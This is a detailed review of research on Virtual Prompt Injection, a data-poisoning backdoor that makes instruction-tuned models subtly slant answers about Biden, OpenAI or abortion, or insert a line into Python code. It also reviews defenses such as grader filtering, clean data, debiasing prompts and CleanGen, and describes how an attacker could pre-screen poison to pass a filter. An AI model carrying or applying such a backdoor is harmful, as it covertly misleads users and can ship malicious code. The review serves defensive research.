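# Defenses against Virtual Prompt Injection tested by Jun Yan and coauthors

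## The attack and how the paper measures it

Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) is an attack on language models through their training data. An attacker adds a small number of doctored examples, and the trained model then answers questions on one chosen topic as if they came with a hidden instruction. It behaves normally on other topics. Jun Yan and eight coauthors at the University of Southern California (USC), Samsung Research America and the University of Maryland described the attack in 2023 and tested several countermeasures.

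Yan, then at USC, did the work as an intern at Samsung. The paper came out in July 2023, with revisions in October 2023 and April 2024. The final version, *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2024), by Yan, Yadav and colleagues, appeared in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The July 2023 version includes the quality filter, in which ChatGPT grades the training examples, and the debiasing prompt, a sentence added to the user's request. It lacks the test of adding clean examples on the attacked topic, which is in the April 2024 version.

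### How the attack works

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it further, on pairs of instructions and responses, to follow requests. These pairs can be cheap to produce. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 pairs written by people, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more for under $500, and trained Meta's LLaMA model on them in three hours. Many developers pay annotators or download public datasets instead of making their own data, which gives an attacker a chance to insert malicious examples.

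Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in data that someone else will train on. It can create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Most earlier research on backdoors in language processing tried to make a classifier give the wrong label, using a trigger unrelated to the input's subject. In VPI the trigger is the subject of the request, so there is no odd word or phrase to search for. Yan and colleagues note that "targeted poisoning attack" would strictly be the better name and that they use "backdoor" loosely.

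In Yan and coauthors' standard example, the attacker picks a trigger scenario, any request that involves discussing Joe Biden, and a virtual prompt, "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a user asks the model to analyze Biden's health care plan, the model responds as if the request had ended with the virtual prompt, although nobody typed it. The model answers the same question about Donald Trump's plan normally.

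The authors also put this as a formula. Let X be the set of all instructions that a user might give, Xₜ the part of X that belongs to the trigger scenario, and p the virtual prompt. The symbol ⊕ joins two texts end to end. The backdoored model M should then behave like this:

> M(x) = the response to x ⊕ p, if x is in Xₜ
>
> M(x) = the response to x, otherwise

(The upper line of the published formula has X instead of Xₜ. This must be a misprint, because X contains every instruction, so the lower line would never apply.) Nobody can list every possible question about Biden, so the attacker defines Xₜ by a description. The model has to learn from the poisoned examples which instructions belong to the topic.

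The attacker in this threat model can only get a small amount of data into the training set, either by publishing a dataset that a developer adopts or by working as an annotator. They cannot change how the developer trains the model, or alter the model or its inputs afterwards. The developer and the users are benign. To defend against the attack, the developer can inspect the whole training set and remove or add data, and anyone who composes the input can attach a sentence to it. Yan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the developer could also be the attacker, wanting to sway the public without leaving traces in the model's input. Filtering or supplementing the training data doesn't protect against such a developer, because the developer would have to do it.

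Ordinary prompt injection places a malicious instruction in the model's input, for example in a web page that the model retrieves, where a careful operator could in principle spot it. VPI leaves no such instruction in the input.

Virtual Prompt Injection adds poisoned examples to the training data. Each pairs an ordinary instruction with a response written to that instruction plus a virtual prompt, which is then removed. A developer reading the data would see a plain request to analyze Biden's health care plan and an answer complaining that the plan lacks detail. No example describes the trigger scenario or spells out the virtual prompt, but the response doesn't quite fit the instruction shown because it also follows the missing prompt. Yan and coauthors expect this mismatch to make the poisoned examples look lower in quality, and the quality filter relies on it.

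The misfit is presumably easier to see with some virtual prompts than with others. A stray line in a Python program is something nobody requested, while a slightly too warm account of Biden's record may pass for a good answer.

### The test bed

Yan and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, whose training set has 52,002 examples. In the main tests, they replaced 520 randomly chosen examples (1%) with poisoned ones and trained the model with Alpaca's own published script. That is a generous number, since 52 poisoned examples were enough to bring negative answers about Biden to 40%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) has since found that 250 poisoned documents in pretraining data compromise models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree.

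There are seven attacks, each with its own backdoored model. Six steer sentiment, positively or negatively, on Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. Their virtual prompts are milder than the one in the standard example, with instructions to make the overall sentiment of the response "subtly more" negative or positive where appropriate. The seventh attack makes the model insert a harmless line into any Python code it writes. The line prints "pwned!" and stands in for the vulnerable or malicious code that a real attacker might choose.

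To check whether an attack had worked, Yan and coauthors asked each sentiment model 200 open-ended test questions about the topic. They generated the questions with ChatGPT and excluded any worded too similarly to the training questions. For the code attack, they used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems.

They report the outcome as one of three rates:

- The negative response rate is the share of answers that ChatGPT rates as negative toward the topic.
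- The positive response rate is the corresponding share of positive answers.
- The occurrence rate is the share of coding answers that contain the inserted line, which a simple text match can establish.

For the two sentiment rates, ChatGPT scores each answer from −5 to +5. Any score below zero counts as negative and any score above zero as positive, so the rates don't reflect how strong the sentiment is.

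### Results without a defense

In the table, the clean model is Alpaca trained on its original data. The last column is the rise divided by the share of the clean model's answers that could still change. For positive steering on Biden, that share is the 17.5% of answers that were not already positive.

| Attack | Rate measured | Clean model | Backdoored model | Rise in points | Rise as a share of the room left |
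|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, negative | Negative responses | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.5 | 45% |
| OpenAI, negative | Negative responses | 6.0% | 72.0% | 66.0 | 70% |
| Abortion, negative | Negative responses | 10.0% | 32.0% | 22.0 | 24% |
| Biden, positive | Positive responses | 82.5% | 93.0% | 10.5 | 60% |
| OpenAI, positive | Positive responses | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 | 83% |
| Abortion, positive | Positive responses | 35.5% | 73.0% | 37.5 | 58% |
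| Python code | Occurrence of the line | 0.0% | 39.6% | 39.6 | 40% |

A defense should return each rate to the value in the clean model's column. That value is zero only for negative steering on Biden and for the code attack. On abortion, 10% of the clean model's answers are negative without any attack, so a defense that lowers the rate from 32% to 10% has removed the attack's whole effect. Lowering it to zero would push the model in the opposite direction. Likewise, the clean model speaks well of Biden in 82.5% of its answers, so a defended model that does the same counts as fully repaired. These rates don't measure whether the clean model is itself fair to Biden.

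Positive steering on Biden produces the smallest rise in points of the seven attacks, but it achieves a larger share of the possible rise than negative steering on Biden does. The clean model already answered so favorably that the attack had few answers left to convert, and the rate of positive answers doesn't show how the attack changed answers that were already positive. The project page for *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* shows three answers to a request for an overview of Biden's position on gun violence. The clean model's answer scores +4 and the positively steered model's scores +5, so both count as positive and the rate stays the same. The negatively steered model's answer, which adds that many critics find Biden's measures insufficient, scores −2 and counts as negative.

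This small gap makes it hard to measure a defense against positive steering. With 200 questions, a rise of 10.5 points is 21 answers. If the questions are independent draws, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about three points. It would then be hard to distinguish a defense that halved the positive steering on Biden from one that did nothing, though the effect of halving the negative steering would be clear.

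The negative rates have their own limit, well below 100%. Some test questions ask for a plain fact, such as whose vice president Biden was, and others ask for his achievements. A model can hardly answer these negatively without answering them badly. Yan and colleagues think this is probably why raising the poisoning rate above 1% did not steer the model any further. They also suggest that the topics differ so much because the pretraining data contain extensive debate about abortion but comparatively little about OpenAI, and an opinion with less text behind it may be easier to overwrite. They did not test this hypothesis.

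The comparison models show that the slanted responses cause the effect. When Yan and coauthors trained Alpaca on extra questions about Biden with ordinary answers instead of poisoned ones, its negative response rate was 0.5%. When they used AutoPoison, a rival method that attaches steered responses to randomly chosen instructions instead of ones about the topic, the rate reached only 10.5%.

They also added the virtual prompt explicitly to the end of the request. With this addition, the clean Alpaca answered negatively about Biden 11.0% of the time, a quarter of the rate produced by the poisoned examples. The more capable text-davinci-003, which had also written the poisoned responses, reached 44.0%, almost exactly the backdoored Alpaca's rate. Alpaca thus responds rather weakly to a sentence about tone at the end of a request, which suggests that the debiasing prompt, a sentence of the same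 kind, may also have little effect.

The attack lowers the quality of the model's answers. GPT-4 graded answers about Biden from 1 to 10 against the user's original request, giving the clean model 7.3, the positively steered model 6.6, and the negatively steered model 5.3. A grader that looks for poor answers should therefore catch hostile ones more easily than flattering ones. People may be worse than GPT-4 at spotting steered answers. When the authors read them, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

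The attack changed almost nothing outside the chosen topic. On 218 general instructions covering 29 skills, the clean model scored 5.1 and the seven backdoored models scored between 5.0 and 5.2. Steering on one topic had little effect on related ones, and the model attacked through Python added the extra line to only 3.0% of its answers to Java questions. That model also solved slightly more of the Python problems than the clean model, 12.8% against 9.8%. A developer running the usual tests of general ability on the finished model would have found no reason to suspect it.

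## Filtering the training data with a ChatGPT grader

The quality filter began as a way to train better models. Alpaca's machine-written training data contains many wrong or irrelevant answers. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade every example and trained a new model on the highest-graded ones. Eight of the nine people who wrote the VPI paper, including Yan, also worked on AlpaGasus, and the VPI paper reuses the method almost unchanged as a defense.

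### How the filter selects examples

An Alpaca example consists of an instruction, a response and sometimes an input, such as a sentence to translate. ChatGPT receives all of this with a request to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5 and explain the score. The developer keeps the example if its score reaches a threshold τ:

> S = {x in V : G(x) ≥ τ}

Here V is the full training set, G(x) is ChatGPT's score for example x, and S is the subset kept for training. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 based on the distribution of scores. This kept 9,229 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples, a little under 18%.

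The threshold is strict. Scores mostly come in half points, and lowering the threshold to 4.0 would keep about 39,000 examples, so some 30,000 must have scored exactly 4.0. One of these compares commercial and investment banks, and ChatGPT described it as mostly accurate but short on detail. The filter therefore discards many sound answers along with the faulty ones, and it can remove a poisoned answer even if that answer doesn't look bad.

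The smaller set worked well for ordinary purposes. Chen and colleagues used the same script to train models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the full and the filtered data, and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 730 instructions from four test sets. At both sizes, the model trained on the filtered data did better on every test set. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 of these instructions and preferred the one trained on filtered data 63 times and the one trained on the full data 33 times, with 64 ties.

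The results on standard benchmarks are more mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% when trained on the full data and 38.8% when trained on the filtered data. Filtering raised its scores by less than a point on each of three other benchmarks, which cover reasoning, reading and Python. A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples scored 36.9% on MMLU, about four points below the model trained on the full data, so choosing the examples well recovered about half of the loss from using less data.

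### What the filter removed

In the July 2023 version of *Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues ran this filter over the whole poisoned training set, using the rating prompt and threshold from AlpaGasus. They expected the poisoned examples to score low because their responses don't match their instructions. The rating prompt contains nothing specific to the attack, such as Biden, slanted opinions or inserted code, so the developer doesn't need to guess what an attacker might want. A search for slanted answers about Biden would miss an attack on another topic.

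The table shows what remained after filtering in each of the seven cases. The number of poisoned examples left is the size of the filtered set multiplied by its poisoning rate. Every set started with 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of its data.

| Attack | Size of filtered set | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left | Attack on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, negative | 9,170 | 0.15% | 14 | Down to about the clean model's level |
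| OpenAI, negative | 9,139 | 0.03% | 3 | Down to about the clean model's level |
| Abortion, negative | 9,199 | 0.70% | 64 | Weakened |
| Biden, positive | 9,260 | 1.14% | 106 | Weakened |
| OpenAI, positive | 9,148 | 0.13% | 12 | Down to about the clean model's level |
| Abortion, positive | 9,217 | 0.90% | 83 | Weakened |
| Python code | 9,142 | 0.07% | 6 | Down to about the clean model's level |

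In an appendix to the later version, Yan and colleagues write that filtering greatly reduces the poisoning rate. It did so for four attacks, whose rates fell to between 0.03% and 0.15%, but not for the two attacks on abortion, and the rate rose for positive steering on Biden.

The filter discards about four fifths of all examples, so the counts of remaining poisoned examples look better than the rates. Discarding the same number of examples at random would leave about 92 poisoned ones. Even against positive steering on Biden, the filter removed four fifths of the poisoned examples, but it left 106, which is slightly worse than chance.

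If examples were discarded at random, the number left out of 520 would vary by about nine either way (one standard deviation). The 106 examples left for Biden and the 83 left for positive steering on abortion are both consistent with random discarding. The 64 left for negative steering on abortion are clearly fewer than chance would leave, though the filter still missed most of the examples it would have had to catch.

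This comparison assumes that ordinary answers on these topics score about as well as the average Alpaca answer. If ChatGPT tends to give open-ended discussions of politics high scores, more than 92 would have survived without any slant, and the filter helped somewhat even against positive steering on Biden. Yan and colleagues had already generated ordinary answers to the same questions for one of their comparison models, and grading those would show whether the assumption holds.

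### The effect on the trained models

Models trained on the filtered data mostly behaved as expected from these counts. Filtering reduced the effect of the code attack, both OpenAI attacks and the negative Biden attack to a level that Yan and colleagues call comparable to training on clean data. They describe filtering as "relatively less successful" against the other three attacks, although it still reduced their effect.

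Positive steering on Biden is the odd case, because the attack weakened even though the poisoning rate rose. Selective removal of poisoned examples can't explain this. The model did see fewer poisoned examples in total and trained for fewer steps, but randomly cutting the data to the same size would have had both effects. Chance may also have played a part, because the undefended attack changes so few answers.

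There is a similar doubt about the successes. In tests without a defense, 26 poisoned examples in the full training set, a rate of 0.05%, were enough to make 26% of the answers about Biden negative. After filtering, 14 poisoned examples remained and the effect was gone, even though they made up 0.15% of the much smaller set, three times the earlier rate. So the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, which would agree with the finding on pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. It is also possible that the 14 remaining examples were the mildest, since they had passed as accurate answers.

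For the code attack, the undefended model needed a poisoning rate of at least 0.5%, or 260 poisoned examples, to learn the behavior. If the attack's success depends on that number rather than the rate, even a random cut, which leaves about 92, might have stopped it.

Training a model on a random subset of the poisoned data would separate the effect of ChatGPT's grading from the effect of having less data. Chen and colleagues included a control of this kind when they studied ordinary quality. The VPI paper has none, so its results show that the filtered models were less affected, but not how much of the difference was due to the grading.

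### Why some poisoned examples passed

In July 2023, Yan and colleagues explained that ChatGPT can easily identify the inserted line of code because it has nothing to do with the request. With sentiment, they found that ChatGPT favors positive content over negative content of similar quality, and they left a better filter to future work. Later versions of the paper drop this passage.

Part of the evidence fits, since more positive than negative poison survived on each of the three topics. On Biden, 106 positive examples survived and 14 negative ones. An example from the trained models shows how flattery can earn a good grade. When asked about the foreign policy challenges facing Biden's administration, the clean model listed conflicts and crises, and ChatGPT rated its answer 7 out of 10. The positively steered model added several sentences about Biden's commitment to allies and to America's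 standing in the world, and received a 9.

However, a preference for positive text cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter removed nearly all the flattering answers about OpenAI and kept many hostile ones about abortion.

How much an attack lowers the quality of the answers is a better guide to whether the filter stops it. In the July 2023 version of the paper, ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 10. The filter stopped negative steering on OpenAI and Biden, which lowered the average grade by 1.7 and 1.4 points, and positive steering on OpenAI, which lowered it by 0.3. It only weakened positive steering on Biden, which lowered the grade by 0.1, and both attacks on abortion, which each raised it by 0.2.

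GPT-4's grades in the later version show the same broad pattern less clearly. They fell most for negative steering on OpenAI and Biden, by 2.6 and 2.0 points. For the other four attacks they fell by 0.7 to 1.0 points, a range too narrow to explain why 12 poisoned examples remained after filtering in one case and 106 in another. The filter graded poisoned responses written by text-davinci-003, so the grades for that model's answers are a closer comparison. When the virtual prompt was added openly, those grades fell by 0.6 to 2.4 points, in an order that more closely matches the filter's success.

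The filter seems to catch poison that makes answers worse but to have no particular ability to catch bias. Yan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, which comes from comparing their quality grades with their filtering results. It would also follow from the rating prompt, because ChatGPT has to rate accuracy, and an answer that mentions only Biden's successes can be accurate in every sentence.

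This argument is somewhat circular, because a language model also supplied the quality grades. In 2023, Yan and colleagues read the negatively steered answers themselves and saw no loss in the model's ability to carry out the request. They suspected that the grades were lower because ChatGPT is biased toward positive text. If they were right, the lower grades partly reflect tone rather than quality, and only human grades could show how much. Either way, the filter is unlikely to stop an attacker whose slanted answers get high grades.

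Later graders are less easily swayed by tone, at least in one test. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the worse answer in each pair an emotional tone and toned down the better one. This reversed 22.3% of the correct verdicts of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the ChatGPT of 2023, but only 3.0% to 8.3% of those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2.

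The newest models may err in the other direction. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges on answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, GPT-6.1 Sol chose it 77 percentage points less often than before, compared with 55 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the worse answer had the tone, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it slightly more often, while the 2026 models chose it slightly less often.

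A filter built on a 2026 model would thus probably give gushing answers lower scores. But these results combine cheerful tones with unhappy ones, and the judges compared two answers instead of scoring one. More importantly, tone is different from favorability. The virtual prompts call for only a subtle slant, and a steered answer can praise Biden's record in sober prose. Neither experiment tests whether a grader would notice such a slant.

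A filter that measures fluency instead of accuracy would not be able to replace the ChatGPT grader. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased training answers had a lower perplexity than ordinary ones (7.8 against 14.1), meaning they were easier for a language model to predict, so a fluency filter would have kept them.

### Costs and ways around the filter

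The obvious drawback is the loss of 82% of the training data. For Alpaca this is tolerable, because training on the smaller set takes 14 minutes instead of 80 and produces a model that is better in most respects. Chen and colleagues had similar success with Dolly, where the filter kept 2,996 of 15,000 examples written by people. A developer who has paid for carefully checked data may be less willing to discard most of it, especially if the data teach facts or a specialized skill.

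Programming is such a skill. Chen and colleagues counted 718 Alpaca examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, and only 85 of them passed the filter. They blame this 88% loss for the filtered model's weaker performance on coding tasks. ChatGPT's low scores for code also explain some of the filter's success against the code attack. If the inserted line had not affected the scores, about 62 of the 520 poisoned Python examples would have survived at the pass rate for code, compared with 92 at the filter's overall rate. Only 6 survived, so the line evidently lowered the scores too.

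The filter also does not show a developer that the data was attacked or on what topic. For negative steering on OpenAI, where it worked best, it discarded 42,863 examples, of which about 517 were poisoned. A developer looking through the discarded examples would find almost nothing but ordinary Alpaca answers.

Yan and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the filter. Such an attacker could run the same grading prompt on their own examples and submit only those that score 4.5 or more. For positive steering on Biden, one example in five already passes, so about 2,550 candidates would yield 520 passing examples, which would make up more than 5% of the filtered training set. For negative steering on Biden, only about one example in 38 passes, so roughly 2,000 candidates would yield 52, the number that produced 40% negative answers in the full training set. Generating 2,000 examples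 would cost about $20 at the rate Taori and colleagues paid for Alpaca's data, plus the cost of grading them. The examples that pass might be milder than the average poisoned example, which would weaken the attack by an unknown amount.

A developer can make this harder by keeping the grader and its prompt secret, or by using several graders. Chen and colleagues also trained good models with Claude 2 as the grader, and with helpfulness instead of accuracy as the criterion. Yan and colleagues used only ChatGPT's accuracy scores, so their tests don't show whether another grader or criterion would have caught the flattering answers about Biden.

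A more radical remedy is to discard every response and have a trusted model write new ones to the same instructions. Because the slant in VPI is entirely in the responses, this would remove it without any need to detect it, provided that the trusted model has no such slant itself. Yan and colleagues did not test this. It would be cheap for a dataset like Alpaca, whose responses were written by a model. If people wrote the responses, it would discard the work that the developer had paid for, and the new model would learn only what the trusted model could already produce.

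## Adding clean examples or a debiasing instruction

A developer who cannot find the poisoned examples can still try to counteract them. Yan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, adding clean topic data (unbiased training examples on the attacker's chosen topic) and adding a debiasing prompt to the user's request after training.

### Clean topic data

An ordinary training set already contains some clean examples on the targeted topic. Alpaca has 131 examples about Python programming, or 0.25% of the set, but only 7 that mention Joe Biden. An attacker's 260 poisoned examples would therefore outnumber the clean ones by two to one on Python and by 37 to one on Biden.

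In an appendix, Yan and colleagues measured how much adding clean examples on the topic would help against negative steering on Biden and against the code attack. They fixed the poisoning rate at 0.5% (260 examples), half the rate in their main tests, and raised the clean topic data from 0% to 1.0% in steps of 0.25 percentage points. The "diluted" columns show the rates expected if the attack weakened in proportion to the poisoned share of the examples on the topic. With one clean example per poisoned one, that share is half, so the attack's rate would halve.

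| Clean topic data | Clean examples per poisoned one | Biden, negative responses | Biden, if diluted | Python, occurrence of the line | Python, if diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 0.5 | 29.0% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 21.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.75% | 1.5 | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| 1.0% | 2 | 13.0% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

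Unmodified Alpaca corresponds to the first row for Biden, since its 7 examples about him are too few to matter. For Python it corresponds to the second row, since its 131 Python examples cut the code attack from 29.3% to 17.1% without the developer adding any.

Adding two clean examples for each poisoned one nearly stopped the code attack, leaving the inserted line in 2 of 164 answers. At the same ratio, 26 of 200 answers about Biden were still negative, while the clean model gives none. The last increase in clean examples, from 390 to 520, reduced the number of negative answers by only three. That difference could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit has leveled off or is still growing slowly.

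The Biden results stay within about three points of what simple dilution would predict. The model seems to have learned both ways of answering and used each about as often as it appeared in the training data. If that pattern continued, lowering the rate to 5% would take about 2,050 clean examples on Biden, and 1% would take about 11,300, more than a fifth of Alpaca's training set. This extrapolates far beyond five measurements, but it suggests that clean topic data reduces a slant but doesn't remove it.

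The code attack weakens in line with dilution until there are as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and then it collapses. The attack may have been fragile, since 0.5% is the minimum poisoning rate for this attack and its effect kept growing as the rate rose to 2%. Using 1,040 poisoned Python examples would have been a harder test of the defense.

Against negative steering on Biden, the quality filter did better, although it faced twice as many poisoned examples.

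### Choosing which topics to cover

Yan and colleagues see two drawbacks to adding clean examples compared with filtering. A developer can easily add clean code in the popular programming languages but can hardly cover every controversial topic, and the extra data makes training more expensive.

The second drawback is minor for any single topic but grows with the number of topics. At Alpaca's prices, 520 examples cost about $5 to generate, and adding them lengthens training by about 1%. Covering a hundred topics with 520 examples each would take 52,000 examples and double the training set, and a hundred topics is still a small part of what people ask about.

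The developer also doesn't know which topic the attacker chose or how many poisoned examples there are. In this experiment, the 520 clean examples outnumbered the poisoned ones two to one, but in the main tests they would only have equaled them in number. An attacker can also pick a small company or a local politician that the training set has no ordinary examples about, and few developers would think to write any.

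Clean examples on neighboring topics, such as other politicians, may do little to protect answers about Biden, since the attack itself barely spread to related topics. It raised negative answers about Kamala Harris by only 1.5 points. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker could add clean examples on related topics to keep the slant from spreading to them.

Adding clean examples about a topic is therefore a reasonable precaution when the list of likely targets is short. It suits programming languages best, since developers usually want more good code in the training set anyway. A developer worried about a particular election could also add clean examples about its candidates.

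### The debiasing prompt

A debiasing prompt doesn't require choosing topics, because the same sentence is added to every request. Yan and colleagues appended a sentence asking the model to respond accurately to the instruction, "avoiding any potential bias." Adding it takes almost no extra work, and users who didn't train the model can do it too.

On the backdoored Alpaca models, the debiasing instruction had almost no effect on sentiment steering. It reduced the code attack somewhat, but much less than the quality filter did. The difference between the two attacks makes sense if the model takes the instruction literally. The line inserted by the code attack plainly doesn't belong in an accurate answer, but a critical remark about Biden may be accurate, and the model has no obvious way to recognize it as bias when its training presented such remarks as the normal answer.

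Alpaca is also a poor test of the debiasing prompt because it follows requests about tone so weakly. In a footnote, Yan and colleagues report a test on a more capable model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which they planted the backdoor using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The debiasing prompt cut the model's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. A clean model gives negative answers 0.5% of the time, so the prompt removed about 60% of the attack's effect.

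This fits another of their results. The 13-billion-parameter Alpaca was better than the 7-billion-parameter one at following an explicit instruction to be negative, while the backdoor was about equally strong in both. Better models may gain more from a debiasing prompt without being more vulnerable to the attack. But the footnote covers only one attack on one model, and that model still criticized Biden in 12% of its answers, so the prompt didn't repair it.

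Yan and colleagues conclude that intervening at inference time, when the model is in use, may not be enough to counter a backdoor planted during training. Their results support this for the one sentence they tried, but they are weak evidence about interventions in general, since a developer can do much more at that stage than add a sentence.

### Clean examples in the prompt

Language models tend to imitate examples placed before a question, and these examples may influence them more than an instruction does. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), including Yan, used this tendency in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*. Their defense is meant for a developer who builds on another company's model through a web service and cannot see its training data or internal workings. The developer adds a few sample questions with clean answers, which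 the paper calls defensive demonstrations, before the user's question.

For the test on VPI, Mo and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 backdoored to answer negatively about Biden or OpenAI. The demonstrations covered a related topic rather than the attacked one, such as Donald Trump for Biden and DeepMind for OpenAI, and a clean Llama 2 wrote their answers. The developer added one or five demonstrations, chosen at random or for their similarity to the user's question.

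| Model and demonstrations | Negative responses, Biden | Negative responses, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Backdoored, none | 48.6% | 80.7% |
| Backdoored, one random | 40.9% | 56.6% |
| Backdoored, five random | 38.2% | 55.3% |
| Backdoored, one similar | 40.5% | 71.5% |
| Backdoored, five similar | 35.5% | 64.1% |

Mo and colleagues call these reductions satisfactory, which seems generous. The best result removed 28% of the attack's effect on Biden and 34% on OpenAI, so the model remained heavily slanted. The same method worked far better against some conventional backdoors, cutting the success rate of one attack on a model that sorts questions by type from 100% to 0.2%. There the demonstrations show how to do the task that the attacker has corrupted, whereas an answer about DeepMind doesn't show how to discuss OpenAI.

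The demonstrations for Biden may also have been poorly suited to debiasing. The clean Llama 2 answered negatively about Trump 75.5% of the time. If the chosen demonstrations were typical, the model usually saw several critical answers about Trump just before a question about Biden. The answers about DeepMind were negative only 5.7% of the time, and the demonstrations removed a little more of the slant on OpenAI than on Biden.

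Demonstrations on the attacked topic might work better. The developer has an advantage here over one who adds training data, because the user's question shows what the topic is. When a user asks about Biden, the developer can look up clean answers about Biden in a prepared collection. But somebody has to write a collection that covers enough topics, and every request becomes longer and takes more compute to process. Mo and colleagues did not test this approach against VPI.

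### Checking the answer against a second model

A prompt relies on the backdoored model to correct itself. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, brought in a second model, called the reference model, to check the answer as the first one writes it. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. A backdoored model should give the attacker's preferred tokens a much higher probability than a model that never saw the poison. CleanGen computes a suspicion score for each token x:

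> s(x) = P(x) / P_ref(x)

P is the probability from the suspect model and P_ref is the probability from the reference model, both given the text so far. The suspect model proposes four tokens at a time. If one of them scores 20 or more, CleanGen discards it and everything after it, takes a replacement from the reference model, and lets the suspect model continue from there.

Li and colleagues tested this on the backdoored 7-billion-parameter Alpaca models from the VPI work. The attack success rate fell from 35% to 2% for sentiment steering and from 45% to 0% for the code attack. The models' scores on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness, did not fall. Generating text took 1.5 times as long under the sentiment attack.

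Other remedies in the same comparison did worse. Further training on clean data left the two success rates at 26% and 38%. Pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights, lowered them to 9% and 0% but also cut MT-bench scores from about 5 to about 3.

CleanGen works entirely at inference time, so the conclusion that Yan and colleagues drew from the debiasing prompt is too broad. Instructing the poisoned model to avoid bias failed, but correcting outputs at inference time can succeed if the correction comes from a model that the attacker hasn't poisoned.

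Such a reference model is not hard to get. It can be weaker than the suspect model and can even contain another attacker's backdoor, but it has to divide text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues made theirs by training a base model on 2,000 public examples. However, the check requires running both models and having access to the suspect model's token probabilities. The check would also miss a slant made up of many small choices, each less than 20 times as likely as in the reference model.

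### Later repair tests

Most later work on repairing backdoored models offers only indirect evidence about VPI. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *BackdoorLLM*, a widely used set of attacks and defenses that includes a version of VPI. Its trigger is the inserted phrase "Discussing OpenAI" rather than the topic itself, and the defense tests cover forced refusals and harmful requests but not sentiment steering. CleanGen reduced forced refusals under this version from 99% to 0.03%, but suppressing a stock refusal is simpler than removing a slant. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) used the benchmark's sentiment-steering data, with an inserted nonsense word or a line stating the year as the trigger.

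Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 on the original VPI data for Biden, OpenAI and abortion. They assumed the model's builder is the attacker, so they used poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1. The results are averages of these scores, not shares of negative answers.

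They tried CleanGen and CROW. CROW is based on the idea that a triggered backdoor causes irregular jumps in a model's internal activity between layers, so it trains the suspect model further to make that activity change smoothly. The table gives averages over the three topics and all poisoning rates for the basic form of the negative attack.

| Model | Negativity score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.13 | 46% |
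| Backdoored, no defense | 0.37 | 46% |
| Backdoored, after CROW | 0.39 | 40% |
| Backdoored, with CleanGen | 0.14 | 46% |

CleanGen removed nearly all of the slant, while CROW removed none on average and made the model less knowledgeable. At a poisoning rate of 5%, CROW lowered the mean score from 0.40 to 0.33, but at 100% it raised the score from 0.39 to 0.46. Even 5% is five times the rate in the main VPI tests, so CROW might do better against an outsider who can slip in only a few examples.

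*CROW* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, reports a much better result, with the success rate of an attack labeled "VPI-Semantic" falling from 38.09% to 0.58%. Another experiment by Das and colleagues may help explain the disagreement. They trained Llama 2 on slanted answers generated by Llama 2 itself instead of GPT-4. When every example was poisoned, CROW reduced the scores from 0.44 to 0.13 on Biden and from 0.58 to 0.10 on OpenAI. So using a topic as the trigger isn't enough to defeat CROW. The source of the poisoned answers may matter more, though the two attacks also differed in their training setup.

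These tests provide little evidence about flattery, because Llama 2 was already so favorable that positive steering moved its average score only from 0.13 to 0.11, leaving almost nothing to repair. Das and colleagues also used the original Llama 2, from before the poisoning, as the reference model, which suited CleanGen unusually well. A user who has only the poisoned model would need a substitute. The earlier Alpaca test used a separately trained reference model, so the 2% that remained there is a better guide to what that user could expect.

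## The argument for securing instruction-tuning data

CleanGen has to run a second model alongside the first. A developer who kept poisoned examples out of the training data would not need it, and Yan and colleagues conclude from their attacks that developers should secure this data. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Developers take training data from third parties.
2. Very few poisoned examples are enough to steer a model.
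3. Readers find the resulting bias hard to notice.
4. Once the model is in use, the attack works without any further action by the attacker.
5. Developers must therefore ensure the integrity of the data before they train on it.
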